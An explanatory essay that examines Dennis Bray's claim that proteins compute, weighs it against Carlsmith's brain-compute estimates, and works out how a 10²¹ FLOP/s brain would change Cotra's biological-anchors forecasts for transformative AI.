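# Computation inside cells and the case for higher estimates of brain compute

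## Bray's claim that proteins compute

Brain compute is the computing power that would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. It is usually measured in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. AI forecasters are interested in it because the brain is the only system known to do everything a person can do, so its workings may indicate how large a computer would be enough to do the same. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the main ways of estimating brain compute and judged 10¹⁵ FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough.

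The default method in the literature for estimating brain compute starts with neurons, the brain cells that receive signals from other cells and pass signals on. A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron fires when its inputs excite it enough. A synapse is the contact through which a spike in one neuron affects the next. *Computing with Proteins* (Ramakrishnan, Bhalla and Tyson, 2009) gives a figure of about 10,000 synapses for a typical neuron. The method multiplies the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second by a small number of FLOPs per arrival to get a synapse-level estimate of brain compute.

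Some writers think such estimates far too low, because they leave out the chemistry inside the cell. Proteins are long chain molecules that fold into particular shapes and do most of a cell's work. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction. The argument for a higher figure runs as follows:

1. Proteins in living cells compute.
2. Their operations far outnumber the arrivals of spikes at synapses.
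3. Human thinking depends on those operations in a way that no cheaper model captures.

Therefore brain compute exceeds synapse-level estimates, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

All three premises have to hold, because liver cells also contain proteins that switch each other on and off, and nobody counts those in estimates of brain compute. Of the three, the claim that proteins compute has the longest record of evidence. Its best-known advocate is Dennis Bray, a Cambridge biologist who began in neurobiology and later built computer models of signaling inside bacteria.

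### Proteins as input-output units

Bray's *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells*, a review article published in Nature in July 1995, used a broad definition in which any protein that turns an input signal into an output signal could, in principle, act as a computational element. An enzyme's input is the concentration of its substrate, the molecule it acts on, and its output is the rate at which it makes product. A receptor is a protein, typically on the cell's surface, that binds a particular molecule. Its input is the concentration of that molecule, and its output is the share of receptors that have bound it. In the simplest proteins, the output rises with the input and then levels off. Proteins with several cooperating subunits give an S-shaped curve, in which the output changes little at first and then rises steeply over a narrow range of inputs, more like a switch.

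Allosteric control gives a protein more inputs. An allosteric protein has a binding site away from where it does its chemistry, and a molecule that attaches there shifts the protein toward a more active or less active shape. Bray's example is aspartate transcarbamoylase, an enzyme that starts the production of some of the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Its two substrates shift it toward the active shape, and CTP, one of the end products, shifts it toward the inactive one. The enzyme's rate therefore depends on three concentrations, and production slows when CTP is plentiful.

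Cells also control proteins by attaching chemical groups to them, most often phosphate. Enzymes called kinases add the phosphate (phosphorylation), and enzymes called phosphatases remove it. Glycogen synthase, which makes the storage sugar glycogen in liver and muscle, has at least ten sites for phosphate, and six or more kinases act on them. Bray compared a protein that receives many signals in this way to a neuron that combines inputs from many synapses.

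A protein needs little extra machinery to act as a logic gate. A protein with two phosphorylation sites, each the target of a different kinase, is an AND gate if it is active only when both sites carry a phosphate. It is an OR gate if a phosphate at either site is enough. Real examples are less clear-cut. Bray described a simulation by Arkin and Ross in which the switch that turns a cell from breaking down sugar to making it behaved as a fairly smooth AND gate in some conditions and as an OR gate in others. Theorists had also shown that suitable chemical reactions could form model neurons, and that these could be linked into a machine that generalizes to a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Because the theorists were free to choose the reactions, this result is not evidence that a cell contains such a machine.

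An AND gate's output lasts only as long as its inputs, so memory requires another mechanism. Bray suggested that CaM kinase II, an enzyme abundant in the brain and especially at synapses, could provide it. Calcium ions, together with a small protein called calmodulin, switch the enzyme on. It then adds phosphate to many proteins, including itself. Once it carries enough phosphate, it stays active regardless of the calcium level, so a brief signal can leave a lasting change. The enzyme also responds to the frequency, number and size of calcium pulses.

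Bray described that final state as irreversible, but how long it lasts in a working synapse is harder to establish. Ramakrishnan and colleagues pointed out that individual synaptic molecules survive for minutes or, at most, days, while some memories last a lifetime. A synapse is also so small that it may contain about five free calcium ions and between a few dozen and a few hundred of the other important signaling molecules, so random fluctuations could flip a switch. Some models still predict that CaM kinase II would go more than a century without flipping by chance. Ramakrishnan and colleagues thought the enzyme more likely to serve short-term storage, with another group of kinases holding longer memories. *Emergent properties of networks of biological signaling pathways* had used computer simulations to trace stable on and off states to feedback between whole pathways, so the stored information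 need not sit in any one enzyme.

### How sharp a phosphorylation cycle can be

A protein molecule usually has only two shapes. The response of a large population depends on how likely each molecule is to be in one or the other, and is often gradual. Cells can get a sharper response from a phosphorylation cycle, in which a kinase keeps adding phosphate to a target protein and a phosphatase keeps removing it. This cycle continually uses ATP, the cell's fuel. In *An amplified sensitivity arising from covalent modification in biological systems*, Goldbeter and Koshland (1981) calculated how sharp the response can be.

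Let x be the fraction of the target that carries a phosphate, and let V1 and V2 be the maximum rates of the kinase and the phosphatase. Each enzyme also has a Michaelis constant, the concentration of target at which it runs at half its maximum rate. K1 and K2 are those constants divided by the total concentration of target, so a small K means that the enzyme is close to saturation when most of the target is available to it. The kinase acts on the unmodified fraction, at the rate V1(1 − x)/(K1 + 1 − x). The phosphatase acts on the modified fraction, at the rate V2x/(K2 + x). In the steady state the two rates are equal, which gives

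V1/V2 = x(1 − x + K1) / ((1 − x)(x + K2)).

If K1 = K2 = 0.01 and 10% of the target carries phosphate, the right-hand side is (0.1 × 0.91)/(0.9 × 0.11), or 0.919. When 90% does, it is (0.9 × 0.11)/(0.1 × 0.91), or 1.088. A 1.18-fold rise in V1/V2 is therefore enough to move the target from mostly off to mostly on. The same change takes a 3.2-fold rise if K1 = K2 = 0.1. If K1 and K2 are equal and very large, the expression reduces to x/(1 − x), which goes from 1/9 to 9, so the change takes an 81-fold rise. Hemoglobin, the textbook example of a cooperative protein, needs about a 4.5-fold change in the concentration of the molecule it binds.

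The response is sharp because a saturated enzyme runs at full speed even when the amount of its target changes. If the kinase is slightly faster than the phosphatase, the amount of unmodified target keeps falling until so little is left that the kinase slows. When the enzymes are unsaturated, the phosphatase speeds up as soon as modified target accumulates, so the two rates balance much earlier.

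Goldbeter and Koshland stated that the response stays steep when each enzyme is present at a tenth of the target's concentration or less, but becomes far less steep when enzyme and target are equally abundant. Cells can therefore produce the effect, but whether a given pathway does so has to be measured. *Ultrasensitive response motifs* recounts that biochemists later found it in several proteins, first in isocitrate dehydrogenase purified from the bacterium *E. coli*. Using measured rates for the enzymes that control glycogen, Goldbeter and Koshland calculated that switching takes seconds in some cases and minutes in others, whereas a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second.

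The x in the equation is a fraction of a population, so the computing element is the whole pool of target protein. The pool's output is one number, however many molecules it contains. Ramakrishnan and colleagues put the accuracy of protein calculations at three to four bits, or roughly 8 to 16 distinguishable levels. Bray's paper sometimes treats the single molecule as the unit and sometimes the population, and the choice makes an enormous difference to any count of molecular operations.

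### How a bacterium steers

Bray's strongest example is chemotaxis, the way bacteria such as *E. coli* swim toward some chemicals and away from others. By 1995, biologists understood the circuit behind it well enough to analyze it part by part.

Receptors in the bacterium's membrane bind particular attractants and repellents. Binding changes the phosphorylation of CheA, a kinase that sits in a complex with the receptors. CheA passes phosphate to a smaller protein, CheY, and phosphorylated CheY diffuses to the motor that turns the flagella, the filaments the bacterium uses to swim. There it changes the motor's direction of rotation, which changes the bacterium's course. A phosphatase called CheZ continually removes phosphate from CheY, so the signal can fall as quickly as it rises. The relay from receptor to motor takes less than a tenth of a second, and diffusion probably limits its speed.

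A circuit with only these parts would respond to the amount of attractant present. To steer up a gradient, the cell must compare the current concentration with that of a moment ago, and two more enzymes make this possible. CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, up to four on each, and the phosphorylated form of CheB removes them. Methylation counteracts the attractant's effect on the receptor's signal, but it changes slowly, over several seconds. If the attractant jumps to a higher level, the phosphorylation of CheY shifts almost at once and the motor responds. Over the next few seconds methylation catches up, and the signal drifts back toward its old value even if the attractant stays at the higher level. The output therefore tracks the concentration's rate of change.

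The methyl groups act as a slowly updated record of recent conditions. Bray applied the word "memory" to a faster part of the circuit, the concentrations of the phosphorylated proteins, which reflect the chemical surroundings of the past few seconds. Both records hold little information and last only a short time.

It is hard to deny that the circuit processes information, since it combines several chemical signals, estimates a rate of change and converts the result into movement, all without a nervous system. Yet a programmer could write the same function in a few lines of arithmetic, while a simulation that followed every molecule of CheY would take far more computation. This gap between the computation needed to perform a circuit's function and the computation needed to model its parts bears directly on the claim that brain compute should scale with the number of molecular events.

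Even a single phosphorylation cycle may have ten or more independent variables, and setting them all by hand to get a desired response soon becomes impractical. Bray and Lay used random changes instead, in a simulation that Bray summarized in the 1995 paper. Their model had two initially identical receptors that bound the same outside molecule and phosphorylated the same target protein inside the cell. Seven rate constants determined its behavior. The program changed the constants at random, measured the amount of phosphorylated target over a range of concentrations, and kept the new version if its response came closer to the one they wanted, a curve with a peak at a chosen concentration.

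From a variety of starting points, the search always arrived at the same kind of solution. One receptor came to bind the outside molecule tightly and phosphorylate the target quickly, while the other bound the outside molecule weakly and held on to the target without phosphorylating it. At low concentrations of the outside molecule, the first receptor dominates and the output rises. At higher concentrations, the second receptor fills up too and keeps target away from the first, so the output falls. Bray suggested that some pairs of high- and low-affinity receptors in real cells may have evolved this way, and compared the process to training an artificial neural network, with natural selection in place of the training examples. The simulation makes that history plausible for a circuit of three proteins, but a neuron contains thousands. Later tools such as BioJazz (Feng, Ollivier and colleagues,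 2015) let simulated networks grow without a preset limit on their complexity.

### Bray's own limits

After describing how proteins could act as gates and memories, Bray questioned how useful it is to say that they compute. Cells do not calculate for its own sake. Many proteins form structures, produce movement, break down unwanted molecules or make particular chemicals, and Bray called it "inappropriate" to compare these to computational devices, even though many of them are allosteric and controlled in the same ways. The description fits pathways whose main function is to carry and process information, such as those in chemotaxis. Even there, Bray considered the analogy artificial because signaling in a living cell merges with ordinary chemistry and motion.

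This leaves the argument for higher estimates with two definitions of computing, which give very different totals. Under the broader definition, nearly every protein in a neuron computes, including those that digest its waste. The narrower definition excludes most of this housekeeping. Carlsmith notes that ion channels in the brain open and close many more times per second than spikes pass through synapses, but writes that "You can't just pick a thing to count, and count it." Anyone counting these events must also show that a computer has to reproduce them to perform the task.

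Bray also considered a nerve cell's processing of electrical signals considerably more complex than the fixed S-shaped response of one allosteric protein. A cell with a million signaling proteins is therefore not equivalent to a brain with a million neurons. In how their units respond to signals, simple artificial neural networks resemble networks of proteins more closely than they resemble networks of real neurons.

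Proteins are also connected differently. They signal by bumping into each other, so the random motion of molecules limits how far and how fast a signal spreads. Cyclic AMP, a small messenger molecule, takes about a tenth of a second to spread throughout a mammalian cell. Proteins take longer, and crowding keeps many of them in clusters where they interact mainly with their neighbors.

Bray observed in the 1995 paper that the electrical responses of neurons come from ion channels, proteins in the cell membrane that can change state in less than 50 millionths of a second. He concluded that the entire short-term behavior of any organism depends on circuits of proteins. That is true, but it does not by itself raise the estimate, because a spike is already the output of such a circuit. A neuron model that gets the spikes right accounts for whatever the channels contributed to them, so adding each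 channel's switching would count the same computation twice. Only proteins whose effects a model of spikes and synapses misses could raise the estimate.

### *Wetware* and the missing number

Bray (2009) presented the idea to general readers in *Wetware*, subtitled *A Computer in Every Living Cell*. The book made the broader argument that the internal chemistry of cells is a form of computation, and that through it organisms embody an image of the world, which accounts for their adaptability, responsiveness and intelligence. Much of the new material concerned whole single-celled creatures. Gitterman's favorable review in Chemistry World, *Wetware. A computer in every cell*, highlighted the amoeba, which devours prey several times its own size, and *Stentor*, a normally anchored protozoan that detaches itself and floats off in search of food.

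The book also suggested how short-lived molecules might hold a lasting memory. As the bioengineer Ideker (2009) reported in Cell, Bray proposed that a complex of proteins could stay in the same active state while its members wore out and were replaced, and so preserve a memory for longer than the life of a cell. Bray denied that single cells are aware in the way people are, though Ideker noted that this wording leaves room for some lesser kind of awareness.

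Ideker admired the book and agreed that every cell contains a type of neural network, but disputed one piece of the evidence. A neural network should keep working when it loses individual parts, and Bray cited the finding that removing a gene usually has no noticeable effect on growth. Ideker replied that those experiments used cells in nutrient-rich conditions. Work by Hillenmeyer and colleagues in 2008 indicated that most genes are essential under some particular stress, so genes that seem dispensable may have specialized functions. Ideker also wished the book had discussed biological computing, the field in which Leonard Adleman and others used DNA to solve hard computational problems.

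Other readers were warmer still. Martinez Arias (2012), in *What does a cell know and how does it know it*, wanted the book to be required reading for graduate students in cell and developmental biology, and expected its computer metaphor to irritate some computing enthusiasts, who would be missing the point. New Scientist's digest, *Wetware by Dennis Bray* (2009), went further than Bray had in 1995, stating flatly that proteins perform all the same operations as a computer's logic gates. These are favorable reviews of a popular book, and they concern its biology.

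None of them mentions an estimate of brain compute, and the 1995 paper contains none, in FLOP/s or any other unit. Its numbers describe parts of cells. For instance, one molecule of the light-sensitive protein rhodopsin can trigger the breakdown of 100,000 molecules of a chemical messenger, and Bray guessed that a vertebrate cell has hundreds of kinds of protein kinase. Another biologist, Brian J. Ford, who treated each neuron as a computer in its own right, made a more dramatic claim in the same period. He wrote in *The secrets of intelligence lie within a single cell* that the human brain may be "a trillion times more capable than we imagine", but he did not state the baseline for that ratio. To get a figure from Bray's biology, someone has to choose a molecular event and count it, as the philosopher Paul Thagard did in 2002 by counting proteins instead of neurons.

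## Whether thinking depends on chemistry that synapse counts omit

Thagard counts proteins and estimates that the brain performs 10²¹ calculations per second, at least 10,000 times Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for spikes, synapses and learning. Carlsmith's range already covers much of what the proteins do. For example, it includes spikes, which are produced by proteins called ion channels.

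When a spike reaches a synapse, it opens calcium channels in the sending cell. The calcium can trigger the release of a chemical transmitter, which binds to receptors on the receiving cell. Channels there then open and shift the cell's voltage. Proteins carry out nearly every step. A synapse-level model replaces this sequence with one number, the synaptic weight, which gives the expected size of the voltage shift. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic, with 256 levels, would be precise enough. Some of the machinery at a synapse may only hold the weight steady, which takes work because its molecules keep wearing out.

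So the third premise holds only if some molecular activity changes what a neuron does in ways that its weights and firing rule don't capture.

### The cell-output argument

Carlsmith's main reason for expecting a small remainder came from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published the study. A process inside a cell can affect a task only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that receives the same signals as the cell and sends the same ones out can therefore replace it, even if the model omits most of the chemistry in between. A set of such models, one for each relevant cell, would perform the brain's tasks. Each model must also keep track of any internal state that affects the cell's later signals.

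This shows that a summary of the cell would be enough, but computing the summary could still take a lot of compute, because a function with a short input and a short output can require enormous work. Carlsmith's example is RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes took about 900 core-years (one core-year is one processor core running for a year) at 2.1 GHz, or some 6 × 10¹⁹ clock cycles. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second in one of 1,000 possible time slots, receives roughly 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second, so it takes in 800 bits in less than a tenth of a second.

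Some tasks with small inputs and outputs, such as factoring integers, can take a lot of computation, but neurons do not appear to be doing anything like that. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that a neuron's narrow input and output channels suggest a simple function between them. Carlsmith suspected that they were right but could not find a version of the argument that yields a number.

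There is no general proof, so the evidence comes from particular circuits. One neuron helps a locust jump away from approaching objects, and the biophysics of its cell body and dendrites (the branches that receive its inputs) seems to compute logarithms, products and sums. A program could do that arithmetic directly. In the stomach of crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that drive the muscles. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties gave similar rhythms, so a model can evidently reproduce the rhythm while getting many molecular details wrong. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biophysical mechanisms also keep the transitions between modes of operation smooth, which most models cannot reproduce. Details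 that seem unnecessary for the rhythm may therefore be needed for these transitions.

### Slow reactions and evolved parts

Much of the chemistry is slow. Many signaling cascades take seconds or longer because they depend on diffusion, and even gene transcription that biologists call rapid takes minutes. Structural change is slower still. Zuo and colleagues found that adult mice lost and gained only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small projections that carry many synapses, over two weeks. Slow processes usually do less computing per second than fast ones, so Carlsmith expected them to add little to the brain's compute.

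But chemistry that takes seconds is not especially slow compared with signaling at synapses, since by Carlsmith's figures the average synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds. A one-second reaction can occur as often as spikes arrive, and a synapse may contain many such reactions. How often a visible change occurs is also weak evidence of how often the variables behind it need updating. Marder warned that slow and fast processes in the nervous system interact, and that the usual practice of separating them partly reflects what experimenters and modelers can handle.

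Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is the clearest case of fast chemistry in learning. The synapse strengthens or weakens depending on whether the sending neuron fires just before or just after the receiving one, and Bhalla, a co-author of *Computing with Proteins*, notes that this requires distinguishing intervals of a few milliseconds. But such precise timing does not always require constant computation, because a program can store the time of each neuron's last spike and calculate the change in strength when the next spike arrives. The amount of computation then still depends on the number of spikes.

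Experts cite evolution on both sides of this question. The computational neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity, and that the brain's complexity is there for good reasons. On this view, natural selection would have used every mechanism that improved information processing. It has certainly produced efficient chemistry. Kempes and colleagues calculated in 2017 that the cell's machinery for assembling proteins comes within about a factor of ten of the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing a bit can dissipate. Two other experts, a physicist and a neuroscientist, drew the opposite conclusion from evolution, arguing that the first neurons probably did something very simple, that evolution tends to recombine simple parts, and that human neurons do not look very different from those of much simpler animals.

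The second argument is weaker if Bray is right about bacteria, because cells were processing chemical signals long before neurons existed. The first argument is also incomplete, because even if selection put every available molecule to use and the molecules matter to the brain, a computer may still get the same result in fewer steps. Noise also limits how much a brain can depend on fine molecular detail. Anders Sandberg argued in 2013 that a brain sensitive to events at that scale would behave erratically.

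### Why learning is the best opening

A model of a neuron's response over the next second can ignore most changes that take an hour, but a model that has to learn new tasks, as people do, can't ignore them. Carlsmith considered the compute required for learning one of the largest uncertainties in the overall estimate.

The ordinary candidates for how the brain learns require little compute. Hebbian rules, which adjust a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run the network. Second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the error, require far more, but Carlsmith found nobody who argued that the brain uses them.

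There is also a theoretical reason to describe each synapse with more than one number. A synapse must change easily to learn, but then new experience overwrites old memories. In 2016, Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a solution in which each synapse has a visible strength linked to a chain of hidden variables. Each variable drifts toward the values of its neighbors, and those further along the chain change more slowly. A brief experience changes the visible strength, but most of that change fades. A repeated experience also changes variables further along the chain, which later pull the visible strength back toward the value the repetition gave it. Molecules in a synapse that react at different speeds could plausibly serve as these hidden variables.

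Carlsmith estimated that such a synapse needs perhaps 2 to 30 times as much compute as one with a single parameter, and called the figure very uncertain. In 2018, Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 variables to each synapse in artificial agents. This made the agents less likely to lose old skills while learning new ones, and the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

Even a factor of 30 would not by itself push the estimate outside Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith put the whole brain's traffic at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. One FLOP for each, multiplied by 30, gives 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The total is much larger if a computer must update every hidden variable each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives. At one FLOP per update, thirty variables at each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would require 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Konrad Kording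 suggested that the figure could also be high because the brain may adjust its ion channels as it learns, and it has considerably more ion channels than synapses.

Carlsmith also wrote that it would be persuasive to show that simple models of learning run into a definite problem, such as forgetting, and that a biologically plausible model that uses more compute solves it. Benna and Fusi's model fits that description and needs only modestly more compute. The brain might learn in a way that takes more compute than their model does, but our not knowing how it learns isn't evidence of that.

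### A cell that remembers an interval

The most direct evidence for memory inside a neuron comes from eyeblink conditioning. An experimenter repeatedly presents a neutral stimulus, followed after a short, fixed delay by one that makes the animal blink. The animal learns to blink to the neutral stimulus at the right moment, so something in its brain has stored the delay. The response depends partly on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire steadily and suppress the blink pathway. After training, the relevant cells briefly stop firing, which allows the animal to blink.

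Most models of how a Purkinje cell learns to time its response place the timing mechanism outside the cell. The upstream network produces a changing pattern of activity, and the cell only has to learn which inputs are active at the right time. Johansson and colleagues tested this in ferrets in 2014. They bypassed the upstream network by stimulating the parallel fibers, which connect directly to the Purkinje cell, with input that had no pattern in time. They also used a drug to block nearby interneurons, which might have supplied the timing. The cell still learned a well-timed response that unfolded over hundreds of milliseconds.

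*A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* (Ricci, Kim and Johansson, 2023) points to a second difficulty for the network account. Network models respond differently when the temporal structure of the test stimulus changes, but the trained cell apparently does not. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* goes further and identifies the Purkinje cell as the location of the memory. According to that paper, of the forms of associative learning seen at the cellular level, only the learned pause has measured properties that match those of the animal's behavior.

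How the cell keeps time is unsettled. Majoral, Zemmar and Vicente (2020), in *A model for time interval learning in the Purkinje cell*, proposed that input from the parallel fibers activates a local store of calcium, which other pathways in the cell can adjust. Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues (2021), in *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses*, proposed that the memory is stored in single synapses, drawing on evidence that the receptor mGluR7 starts the response. Ricci and colleagues offered their own model as a proof of principle that a cell could keep time internally.

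These experiments support part of the third premise, since the stored interval affects behavior and an ordinary synaptic weight does not seem to hold it. They give little support for a higher FLOP/s estimate. A program could store the interval as one number and count down from it, and Majoral and colleagues needed only a few computational steps. If every synapse stored its own interval, as Mandwal and colleagues' proposal would allow, the model would gain about one variable per synapse, fewer than Benna and Fusi's model already has. The evidence also comes from only one reflex and one unusual type of cell.

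The psychologist Randy Gallistel draws a much broader conclusion. He argues that a brain must store facts such as durations in a form that later computations can read, that synaptic weights are poorly suited to this, and that molecules inside neurons are the likelier site. Samuel Gershman proposed a compromise in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2023), in which molecules hold a lasting model of how the world produces what the animal observes, and synapses hold the animal's current inferences about the causes. If either view is right, thinking depends on what happens inside cells. But molecular storage would mainly increase the memory a computer needs. How much it would add to the FLOP/s depends on how often the brain reads or rewrites what it has stored, and the debate has not produced an estimate of that rate.

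### An expensive neuron without protein circuits

The best evidence for a very high estimate comes from electrical behavior. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cortical cell. They needed a network five to eight layers deep to match the simulation's output with millisecond precision.

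Carlsmith estimated the compute required from an earlier version of the study, which used seven layers of 128 channels. The first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps for each channel, which takes 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers add 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million. Each multiplication is paired with an addition, and the network runs 1,000 times a second, so one neuron takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, slightly more than Thagard's figure.

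The difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which admit current only when they have bound transmitter and the local voltage is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on what its neighbors on the same branch are doing. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA conductances from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it. NMDA receptors are proteins, but the added complexity came from how their currents combine across the dendrites. The result did not involve Bray's protein circuits, such as cascades of kinases and phosphatases.

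The figure was also an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a smaller model fitted to data from the same kind of simulated cell. It keeps a set of memory variables that fade at different rates. The version that needs the fewest parameters first groups neighboring inputs into branches, as a dendrite does. It predicts the cell's output accurately with 8,104 parameters, whereas Carlsmith's arithmetic implies about 9 million for the earlier network. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the smaller model needs about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for the brain. By this rough conversion, the estimate falls by about three orders of magnitude but remains above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

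Both networks reproduce a simulation, and nobody knows how much of its precision is needed for thinking. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing whether a real neuron can be trained to do something that a deep network can do, such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons do more than simple models allow. Without such a result, the network's size may reflect only how much computation it takes to model a neuron. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which cannot do a supercomputer's work even though predicting it may take one.

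### What the experts thought, and Carlsmith's verdict

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, who often differed over where the burden of proof lies. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, accepted that the brain might in theory rely on complex chemical computations in protein circuits, but Carlsmith cites him as someone who starts from simple models that have had some success and asks for a strong reason to add to them. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the nematode *C. elegans*, preferred to plan for the most demanding case until it is clear how much models can be simplified. His experience there led him to doubt that very simple neuron models would be enough. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. This is a reason for caution about simple models, although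 a shortage of FLOP/s does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

Blake Richards, who works on how brains learn, reported that some neuroscientists take seriously the idea that molecular processes do a lot of computing. His own best guess was only about one FLOP per spike through a synapse, perhaps slightly more, and another factor of ten for learning. Eric Jonas had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store, and said that discoveries such as non-coding RNA had changed his sense of what biological systems can do. He thought computation in dendrites could conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude to a simple model. De Schutter wanted researchers to study the underlying mechanisms before deciding what to leave out, because many common simplifications are made out of habit.

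None of these doubts comes with a calculation that derives the required FLOP/s from protein circuits. Carlsmith judged 10¹⁵ FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He also estimated the compute needed for a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, giving probabilities of about 15% below 10¹³ FLOP/s, 30% from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, 30% from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, 20% from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹, and 5% above 10²¹. The last probability is low partly because the brain can use at most about 10²⁰ molecules of ATP, which supply its energy, per second, and Carlsmith expected it to use at least one for every FLOP that a computer would need.

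The 5% explicitly allows for biochemical interactions that take the brain little effort but would take very many FLOPs to reproduce. These are the judgments of Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, who warned that the choice of experts may have favored low estimates. His list of sources includes Thagard and Bhalla but not Bray, so his judgments are not a reply to Bray. He also suggests studying molecular signaling inside cells more closely, along with the FLOP/s it might imply.

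## What a higher estimate would do to AI forecasts

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work on brain compute to forecast when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. Such a model would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Brain compute enters the calculation more than once, so raising it a millionfold can raise the estimated compute needed for training by much more than a millionfold.

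### From brain compute to a date

Cotra started from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten, judging the neural networks of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. This gave 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra then assumed, based on the networks of the time, that a model uses about 30 FLOP per subjective second for each parameter (a value adjusted in training). That gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain.

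The cost of training then follows from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train the model. Cotra took α to be about 0.8 and K about 1,700, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change improves or worsens the model. It might be a second for predicting the next word. For the ability to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, Cotra thought it might be months or years, because natural selection acted on that ability over whole generations.

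With a horizon of about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, and the median for horizons of this order of magnitude was lower, about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

Three of Cotra's six "anchors" use short, medium and long horizons. A fourth, the genome anchor, keeps the brain-sized F and a long horizon but sets P at 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. The lifetime anchor starts from the total computation a brain performs in its first 32 years, and the evolution anchor starts from the total computation in animal brains since neurons appeared.

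Cotra's forecast then estimates when someone could pay for these totals. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, the forecast assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen about a millionfold. It also assumes that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and that better algorithms halve the FLOP required every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. The forecast gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

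### Raising the brain to 10²¹ FLOP/s

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to change. If Thagard's protein count is right and the brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s rather than 10¹⁵, the total over a billion seconds rises from 10²⁴ to 10³⁰ FLOP. Cotra multiplied the lifetime total by about 1,000, partly because artificial networks need far more data than people do. The same adjustment raises the higher figure to 10³³ FLOP.

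The three horizon anchors rise further. F goes up by six orders of magnitude, and if P rises by the same amount, the data requirement goes up by 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 orders and total training compute by 10.8. That is more than the nine orders of magnitude between horizon lengths of one second and 32 years, the full range of Cotra's largest source of uncertainty.

| Anchor | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Weight | Median if the brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s |
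|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10³³ |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 6 × 10⁴¹ |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 × 10³⁹ |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 6 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 10⁴⁷ |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The lifetime median rises by only five orders of magnitude because Cotra had already moved it from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, reasoning that companies would have built transformative AI by 2020 if so little computation were enough. The evolution figure assumes that the same millionfold correction applies to other animals, mainly the tiny worms whose brains Cotra put at about 10,000 FLOP/s each. Cotra noted that simulating early ancestors' DNA might take more computation than simulating their few neurons, and left the evolution estimate high partly to allow for such omissions.

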